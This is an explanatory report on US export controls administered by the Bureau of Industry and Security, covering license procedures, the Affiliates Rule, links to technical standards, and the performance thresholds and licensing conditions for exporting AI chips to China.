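# US Export Controls on AI and Biotechnology and Their Link to Technical Standards

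## What BIS is and what technical standards are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Department of Commerce agency that controls exports of goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. It decides which AI chips, AI models and laboratory machines American companies may send abroad, to which buyers and on what terms. Technical standards are agreed specifications and test methods, such as the one that lets phones from different makers join the same Wi-Fi network. Export controls and standards are linked because officials rely on measurements and tests to decide what may leave the country, and because engineers from different countries who write a standard together exchange technical information that export law may cover.

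### BIS and dual-use items

The U.S. Department of Commerce, on its page *Bureau of Industry and Security*, gives the agency two jobs: running an effective system of export control and treaty compliance, and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". In *BIS guiding principles*, the agency calls security its "paramount concern".

*Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, describes BIS's daily work. BIS writes the rules, and it decides license applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. It checks that foreign buyers are reliable and use the goods as they promised. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies. Exports to anyone on the list need a license, even for items that otherwise would not. BIS's special agents investigate violations.

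BIS is small for that range of work. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the budget had roughly doubled. But most of the new positions went to an office that protects US communications networks from risky foreign technology, which is separate from controlling exports. Export Administration, the branch that writes export rules and handles licenses, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the United States had imposed broad new controls on Russia and tightened those on China in that time. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce.

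A "dual-use" item has both civilian uses and uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. GAO gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples. BIS explains in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* that its regulations also cover purely civilian goods, and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the State Department's arms rules. Even an office chair is covered, and though it can be exported almost anywhere without a license, it probably can't be sent to a company on the Entity List without one.

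### The statute, the regulations and the separate rules for arms

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Before that, presidents had used emergency powers to keep the export control system running for nearly a quarter-century. ECRA requires the president to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, for any item under US jurisdiction, whether the sender is American or foreign. The law also covers some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as work on nuclear explosive devices. It applies to technology as well as goods, and defines "technology" to include information, "in tangible or intangible form", that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a drawing or explaining something in a meeting can therefore be an export.

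BIS implements ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. ECRA sets out the purposes and powers, and the EAR contain the lists of items, performance thresholds, country groups and exceptions. For example, the speed at which an AI chip starts to need a license is set in the EAR, so BIS can change it without going back to Congress. It often does so by interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency still collects public comments.

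Congress did say what the powers are for. ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for security, foreign policy or international obligations. The purposes include keeping US forces superior, stopping the spread of weapons and protecting human rights. Congress then added cautions:

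- The United States must keep its lead in science and technology, which requires American companies to be competitive abroad, and officials must keep evaluating what controls do to that lead.
- Controls work best when several countries apply them together.
- Controls that one country applies alone, to items widely available elsewhere, are generally less effective.

A final paragraph permits officials to use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives". Read literally, this requirement is hard to meet, because a control that improves security will often reduce an American company's sales. Congress did not say how to weigh the objectives against each other, so both sides of an argument about chips can cite the same part of the statute.

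Weapons go through a different system. The State Department licenses exports of defense articles and services under the Arms Export Control Act, using the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and a catalog called the US Munitions List. The department authorized $226.8 billion in private sales in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). A company must determine which system covers its product before applying for a license, and if it can't tell, it can ask the State Department for a ruling. The government sometimes moves products between the systems, as it did in March 2020 when it shifted certain firearms and ammunition from State to Commerce. The Treasury Department also administers economic sanctions, which can block a sale on their own.

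### What technical standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is an agreed specification, test method or practice. It may define the shape of a plug, the format of a radio signal, the procedure for measuring a chip's speed or how a company manages the risks of its AI systems. Most standards are legally voluntary, but a company may still have to follow one to sell its products, because few people would buy a phone that didn't follow the Wi-Fi standard. A standard becomes compulsory when a regulator writes it into a rule or a customer writes it into a contract.

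Many bodies publish standards, and they differ in who gets a vote:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member body per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, fills the American seat. A joint committee of the two organizations wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI inside an organization.
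- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency for telecommunications and radio spectrum. Its members are governments, though companies take part in its technical work.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society. Its 802.11 standards are the basis of Wi-Fi.
- Private consortia are groups that companies form around a particular technology. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group is one, and MLCommons, which publishes speed tests for AI hardware, is another.

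Most standards organizations draft standards in a similar way. A member proposes a topic, and a working group forms, made up largely of engineers whose employers pay for their time. They submit technical contributions, argue over drafts and revise them until most objections are gone. The members then vote, and the organization publishes the text.

Private organizations write most standards in the United States. *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a 2024 BIS rule, calls the American system "open, voluntary, decentralized, and led by the private sector". The system works this way partly because engineering societies and trade associations built it, starting in the late nineteenth century. Congress endorsed it in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, under which federal agencies should generally use private consensus standards instead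 of writing their own. The system also reflects a judgment that the people who make a technology know it best and will pay to get the details right. Other governments play a larger role. The European Commission formally asks European standards bodies for standards that support its laws, and in China a state agency oversees the work.

The American arrangement has a weak point that matters for export controls. Federal experts sit on committees, but they cannot replace industry participants. If a company's lawyers decide that a working group is too risky to attend, the United States has fewer representatives in it.

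Companies care who writes technical standards because they have money at stake. A company whose design becomes the standard already has a product that complies, and it may own patents that its rivals must license. Governments care partly for the same reason and partly because members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A committee's text can therefore govern access to many markets at once. The US government published a national standards strategy in May 2023 that named biotechnology, communications and quantum technology among its priorities.

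BIS goes further and treats any obstacle to American participation in standards work as a threat to national security, arguing that other countries are "already racing to replace" American participation with their own leadership and standards. The agency based much of this account on comments from US industry, which wanted looser rules. The commercial argument is easy to believe, since companies that stay away may have to manufacture to specifications that foreign competitors chose. The security argument depends on the standard. Who writes an encryption method or a mobile network protocol can affect who can spy on whom, but it is hard to make the same case for a connector.

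### Different aims inside the Commerce Department

BIS is part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which also houses agencies with different missions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's measurement laboratory. It advises on standards, helps write them and publishes voluntary guidance, but it does not decide what companies may export. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The International Trade Administration works to increase exports. In *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (October 2026), the department credited that agency's Advocacy Center with more than $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025, compared with $73.4 billion over the same period of the Biden administration. The figure counts deals that the government lobbied for, some of which would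 presumably have happened anyway.

The International Trade Administration's work now includes promoting AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the name "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Official texts have used the new name since then, but existing regulations, including the EAR, keep the old wording. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), points out a possible problem for standards work, which is that federal vocabulary may drift away from the terms in international industry standards.

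The main promotional effort began under the older name. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages that US officials would present to foreign buyers. A package includes hardware, data, models, security and finished applications. In an International Trade Administration announcement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said he hoped the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". On November 16, 2026 Commerce named the first 33 groups. The chosen packages get priority attention from US diplomats, priority referrals for federal financing and faster export control reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

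The faster reviews are an odd offer from a sales program, since BIS runs the reviews and is supposed to decide them on security grounds. They also depend on the licensing branch, whose staff hardly grew in the decade to 2024.

In November, the Commerce Department both tightened and loosened its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department released an interim final rule on the day it named the 33 groups. The rule restricts a route by which AI chips were escaping its controls. The department also agreed to let tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips go to Qatar, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

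A government can sell to partners and refuse rivals without contradiction, and most officials would describe the policy that way. The policy is harder to defend when a restriction affects the partners. In June 2026, while the trade agency was still accepting proposals for its export packages, the administration put export controls on a new model from the AI company Anthropic, which then withdrew the model altogether. *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), relayed reporting by the American outlet Axios on the reaction. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, took the episode as a sign that policymakers no longer valued the thinking behind the export program. An unnamed person in the industry expected foreign customers to hesitate before buying American AI that Washington could switch off at any time.

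Critics made these predictions in the week after the event. They look too gloomy, at least about sellers, since Commerce still found 33 groups to designate five months later. A list of sellers isn't evidence of whether foreign buyers have become more cautious.

### Two links between export controls and standards

Export decisions depend partly on standards and tests. To separate restricted chips from ordinary ones, BIS needs a quantity that companies can calculate and inspectors can check, so the details of the measurement method help determine which chips companies can legally ship. For AI models, which are harder to measure, the government looks to tests of what a model can do, including CAISI's.

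Export rules also apply to the writing of standards. This became a problem in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the same committees as American ones, and a technical contribution to a shared working group could count as an export to a restricted company. BIS acknowledges that American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies as it restricted more of the participants. In 2020, it issued a rule to permit some of these exchanges, and it rewrote the rule in 2022 and 2024.

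## How BIS decides whether an export needs a license

An American engineer who wants to show a drawing to a colleague from Huawei faces the same questions as a company that wants to ship a machine tool abroad. Exporters answer most of these questions themselves, and BIS usually learns of a planned sale only when the company applies for a license or asks for advice. A company that misclassifies its product still needs any license that the correct classification requires.

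BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* divides the work into 29 steps. They come down to six questions:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR at all?
2. Does the Commerce Control List name it, and under which Export Control Classification Number (ECCN)?
3. Does that classification require a license for the country of destination?
4. Does the buyer, or the intended use, require one?
5. Does a license exception remove the requirement?
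6. If not, what policy will officials apply to the application?

Suppose a company in California wants to sell a flow cytometer with 30 detectors to a university in Chile. A flow cytometer is a laboratory machine that measures several characteristics of individual cells at once. BIS tightened its controls on such machines in January 2025.

### What the EAR cover

The EAR cover everything physically inside the United States, including goods in transit between two other countries, and everything of US origin, wherever it is. The cytometer meets both criteria, so the company has to go through the remaining questions to find out whether the sale needs a license.

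BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also lists what the EAR doesn't cover. Other agencies have exclusive control over some items, as the State Department does over arms. Printed books, sheet music and children's picture books are exempt. Most information that anyone may obtain and share freely is also exempt, as are the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The EAR doesn't cover a manual that the cytometer's maker posts on its public website, but it does cover the maker's unpublished factory drawings. Standards-related activity has a separate exclusion.

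The machine remains under US jurisdiction after the sale. If the Chilean university ships it to a laboratory in Beijing, that is a reexport, and the university must ask the same questions about China that the California company would have asked before exporting there. If the university sells it to a mining company in Chile, that is an in-country transfer, which can require a license if the new owner or use is restricted.

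Goods made abroad come under the EAR in two main ways. One is the de minimis rule, which depends on how much controlled American content a product contains:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product

"Controlled" content means parts, software or technology that would need a license for that destination if sent there separately. For most countries, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent. A Swiss instrument worth $200,000 with $30,000 of controlled American parts has a share of 15 percent, so it would come under the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to Chile. For some products, any amount of American content is enough, including certain chipmaking equipment and foreign goods with American parts designed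 for military use, if those goods are going to a country under a US arms embargo.

The other way a foreign-made product can become subject to the EAR is through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even to a product with no American parts. BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out several versions of the rule in a table. Each version specifies the kind of product covered and the American technology or software used to make it, either directly or through the factory's equipment. It then adds a condition about the destination or what the seller knows. For example, a chip made in Taiwan on a machine that is itself the product of American technology is subject to the EAR if the seller knows the chip will go into something that certain companies on the Entity List make, buy or order. Testing equipment counts too, if the factory needs it for production. Nearly all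 advanced chip factories use some American equipment, so the rule gives BIS great influence over an industry whose factories are mostly in Asia.

Sharing technology can be an export even when nothing leaves the country. If engineers in California show the cytometer's production drawings to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the EAR treat this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, but not the compiled code that a computer runs. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian citizen who later becomes British counts as British, even if they keep their Indian passport. US permanent residents and naturalized citizens are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

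### From classification to a review policy

The company next looks for its machine on the Commerce Control List. It can classify the machine itself or ask BIS, which must answer. The relevant entry is ECCN 3A069, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), this entry covers flow cytometers with at least 26 detectors or channels, and any specially designed for spectral analysis. It excludes machines that US regulators have cleared as medical devices. The 30-detector research model is therefore on the list, while a similar model cleared for hospital use may not be. A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99, as most ordinary consumer goods are.

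Each ECCN lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. For most entries, the company looks up those reasons on the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the box means the export needs a license. The national security control on the cytometer applies to every destination outside Country Group A:1, a group that includes Germany and Japan. Chile is not in the group, so at this stage the sale needs a license.

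The company must also check whether the university is on the Entity List or the list of people BIS has barred from exporting, and whether the machine might end up in a weapons program. These checks apply to every item subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), the seller of an EAR99 product can skip the Country Chart but must still make them. In this example, the university passes.

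A license exception lets an exporter ship without a license if the shipment meets certain conditions. The exporter decides whether it does, without asking BIS. One exception, GBS, covers certain items sent to a long list of countries that includes Chile. The cytometer is eligible, so the company can send it without a license. If the university were on the Entity List, the company could not use GBS, because exceptions generally do not override restrictions on buyers and uses.

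The result would differ for other destinations. Lebanon is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5 and also in D:1, a group of countries that raise national security concerns.

| Destination | Does the Control List require a license? | Does GBS apply? | Policy for an application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | No | Not needed | Not needed |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
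| Lebanon | Yes | No | Case-by-case review |
| China | Yes | No | Presumption of denial |

Under case-by-case review, officials ask whether the machine would add significantly to a country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. The same policy covers the technology for developing or producing the machine, so the company would probably be denied a license to show its drawings to the Chinese engineer in California.

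### How four departments review an application

BIS receives the application, but Defense, Energy and State may review any that they choose. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives each stage a time limit in calendar days:

1. BIS has 9 days to check the application. It can approve it, return it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the other departments.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, with reasons. If a department misses the deadline, BIS assumes that it has no objection.
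3. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal.
4. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior group, decides by majority vote within 11 days, and a dissenting department again has 5 days.
5. The Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, votes within another 11 days. The head of a department that loses has 5 days to appeal to the president.

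These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application or send it to the president. Time doesn't count toward the limit while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, checks a foreign buyer on site or consults another government, so an application can legally take far longer than 90 days.

The departments also work with unequal information. GAO found that BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense or Energy could access. Energy officials didn't always know that a report existed. Some reviewers told GAO that they had recommended denial only to trigger the dispute process, because everyone receives the documents in a dispute.

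Defense officials also said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing this for five, and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had made or did not apply to the transaction. Even if BIS was right, the other departments had no chance to disagree, and they found out only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult them before removing conditions.

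### Volumes, waiting times and staff

BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. In calendar year 2025 the number fell to about 30,500, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, and the average application took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023.

Critics of the current administration often cite those two averages. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited them in a July letter accusing BIS of slowing its licensing "to a trickle". The comparison leaves out 2024, for which BIS gives an average of 60 days, so almost all of the increase came before President Trump returned to office. BIS also points out that a 43-day government shutdown held up reviews in late 2025.

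Exporters report much longer reviews than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 30 percent of the companies thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines, and 47 percent thought the same of the other departments' export control offices.

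Neither survey can establish the true average processing time. The CSIS survey had only 31 substantive answers, its figures are self-reported, and companies with stalled applications had the most reason to reply. The official average is also incomplete because it covers only the applications that BIS processed during the year. A long-delayed application doesn't raise that average until officials finish processing it.

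The surveys and the official average could both be right if BIS still processes many applications at about the official pace while a smaller group makes almost no progress. Chip companies' own data fall between the two. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites an industry average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025.

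Staffing explains some of this, though it is hard to say how much. Of the 585 positions GAO counted in fiscal year 2024, 52 were vacant. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes an agency of 500 people and the departure of a series of longtime officials. Warren's letter mentions a staff loss of roughly 20 percent, but that figure is for the whole Commerce Department. She also cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was delaying applications to review their paperwork, and asked whether the dispute committees still met regularly.

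Licensing policy has also changed. BIS says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, and it contrasts the more than 2,100 licenses the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List with 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The first figure covers four years, but the monthly rate still fell from about 44 to fewer than two. For these companies' suppliers, a license requirement that once meant paperwork is now close to a ban, although the requirement itself may not have changed.

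House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would set a firmer deadline by directing BIS to decide on license applications within 90 days. BIS would also have to report more to Congress and undergo an audit of its reviews.

### How BIS makes and changes the rules

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule, take comments and then wait before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from all three requirements. The usual argument for the exemption is that companies warned of a control could rush shipments out before it began.

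BIS often takes comments after a rule has taken effect. Its interim final rule on flow cytometers took effect on January 16, 2025, the day it was published, and the public had until March 17 to comment. Machines already on their way to a port could continue under the old terms if they left before February 18. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the chip rule of November 2026, also took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments. Companies that want changes send their comments to BIS, although BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

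BIS can act faster still by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a company that a particular export now needs a license. Under the foreign direct product rule, for instance, an official can give this notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. The letter is useful when officials learn of a worrying shipment that no existing rule covers. It binds the company that receives it, but BIS doesn't have to publish it, so a competitor may go on selling a similar product without knowing that the government objects, and outsiders can't examine the reasoning. BIS used such a letter for Anthropic's model in June 2026.

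Congress asked for a slower process for new technologies. Section 1758 of ECRA requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Commerce must work with Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, give the public notice and a chance to comment, and try to persuade the international export control groups to adopt the same controls. BIS began asking for public comments in November 2018, and by mid-2025 it had sent Congress ten reports on its progress.

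BIS can still use its general powers despite section 1758. It described the cytometers as part of a fast-developing field, but relied on the section 1762 exemption for them and took comments afterward. In its annual report for 2025, BIS says that work on emerging technologies "will lead to" new controls but does not name a technology.

BIS has used its rulemaking powers less in the past two years. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half. Warren says BIS added no entities to the Entity List between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026. It made 465 additions in fiscal year 2023.

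### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS made its largest recent change to the Entity List, adding no names but changing how the restrictions apply to subsidiaries. Until then, they applied to a listed company and to any part of it that was not legally separate, such as a branch. A legally separate subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not, and a listed company could set up a new one whenever it needed to.

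The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS (2025) explains that the ownership could be direct or indirect, and that the shares of several listed owners counted together. If one listed company held 30 percent of a distributor and another held 25 percent, the total was 55 percent, so exports to the distributor needed the same licenses as exports to its owners. The restrictions also passed down a chain, from a subsidiary to the companies it owned. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025) notes that the rule covered affiliates of companies on BIS's Military End-User List and of some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. Exporters who had been checking names against a list now had to find out who owned their customers, directly or indirectly.

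After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that China in turn suspended its October 9 restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China also agreed to issue general licenses for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

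A few days before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027, and left the public comments on the original rule for a later rulemaking. China's commerce ministry responded by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026).

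Warren objects that the suspension lets listed companies evade controls through firms they partly own, the problem BIS wrote the rule to solve. The argument for the suspension is that American manufacturers, including arms makers, need Chinese minerals, so the trade also provided some security. Both points are fair. But ECRA permits only necessary controls, and it is harder to argue that this one is necessary after the government traded it away for a year and then for two more months.

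Exporters have to prepare for either outcome. The EAR text that BIS published online in April 2026 still contained the 50 percent test, although the test had no legal force at the time. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) advised companies to keep assessing their dealings with foreign affiliates during the suspension, because the rule returns automatically unless the government acts again.

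## Limits on AI chips and the rules for selling them to China

An AI chip goes through the same licensing steps as the flow cytometer, but its classification depends on a calculation. The entry for the most powerful chips, ECCN 3A090, sets limits on a chip's computing speed, both in total and per square millimeter of silicon. Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, has repeatedly made versions for China that fall just under the limits, and BIS has repeatedly changed its rules in response.

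### TPP, performance density and the 3A090 thresholds

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with its precision:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. AI chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and TPP puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000 either way. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The speed in the formula is a theoretical peak. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets.

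The way a chip's speed is counted can change how the rules treat it. Nvidia advertises its H200 chip at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The EAR count only dense calculations, which the H200 performs at 1,979 trillion per second. That speed gives it a TPP well below 21,000, the limit BIS now uses to decide which chips it will consider for China. The sparse figure would give it a TPP of about 31,700, far above the limit.

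The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts, which means roughly the 16-nanometer generation and newer.

ECCN 3A090 uses the two measures to define two tiers of processors:

- 3A090.a, the stricter tier, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
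- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters need a license to ship data center chips in the stricter tier to China. For lower-tier chips, they can often use a license exception if they notify BIS in advance. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800, so most gaming cards are exempt.

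The table applies the formulas to the published specifications of three Nvidia chips. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below 3A090, but needs a license under a 2025 letter |
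| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a, case-by-case review if conditions are met |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 1,600 | About 22 | About 8,000 | 3A090.a, presumption of denial |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. It also stays under the 3.2 density threshold because Nvidia used the same large die as in its fastest Hopper chips but disabled much of its computing capacity, so the reduced performance is spread over a large area.

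### The loophole behind each change

BIS's first limits on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large AI model takes many connected chips, so limiting connection speed seemed sensible. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but needed no license because their connections were slower.

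In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and adopted the present thresholds. It added performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to get the same computing power. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, to keep Chinese firms from buying the chips through a third country or a foreign branch.

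The H20 exploited a different weakness. TPP measures calculation, but when a trained model generates text, the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, a restricted chip with more than six times the H20's TPP. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or connection speed, needed a license for China. The administration reversed course that summer and said it would grant the licenses.

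In January 2025, BIS issued two rules dealing with other routes. One followed the discovery that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made parts that ended up in Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei was on the Entity List. Under it, BIS presumed that advanced logic chips from unapproved designers belonged in 3A090.a unless the factory or another qualified company could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

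The other rule required a license to export the most powerful chips to almost every country and set quotas for many of them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the worldwide requirement remained in the regulations, while BIS kept enforcing the older license requirement for China and other countries of concern, and for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere.

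### Chipmaking equipment and memory

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones, so BIS controls the machines as well. Since October 2022 it has required licenses for equipment and other items going to Chinese factories that make any of three kinds of advanced chip:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometers or below
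- flash storage with at least 128 layers

American citizens and residents also need a license to help such factories with production, even if they supply no American goods. This requirement affected engineers who serviced machines at Chinese plants.

The United States can't enforce these limits alone, because some essential chipmaking machines come from other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on other advanced equipment in 2023.

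In December 2024 BIS added controls on two dozen types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more entities on the Entity List. It also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in nearly all advanced AI chips. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included all high-bandwidth memory then in production. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of this memory, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule to apply the control to foreign-made products. A Chinese company that can design a good AI processor still needs a supply of this memory, which is harder to make than ordinary DRAM. How much these measures have slowed China is disputed.

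### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS put this into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which became final on January 15 without a comment period. Chips in the 3A090.a tier still need a license, but for those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

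BIS didn't explain how it chose those numbers. The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits just above the faster one. The bandwidth limit also covers the H20's memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure.

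An applicant has to certify that the sale meets a long series of conditions, and without the certification the presumption of denial returns. The conditions on supply and volume are:

- **American customers come first.** The export must not delay any order from a US customer for any of the applicant's advanced chips. Nor may it divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users.
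- **China gets at most half as much.** The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the TPP of that model shipped for use in the United States since its launch.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The cap also makes it pointless to design another chip especially for China, since a model with no American sales could not be exported there.

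Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not be for a military or military-intelligence user, for weapons work or for anyone on the Entity List, and the same limits apply to remote access. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any intended remote users that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places. A cloud provider may not give model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

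The final condition requires an independent laboratory to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity before each shipment. The laboratory tests a sample that it picks from each batch. It must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, and it can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

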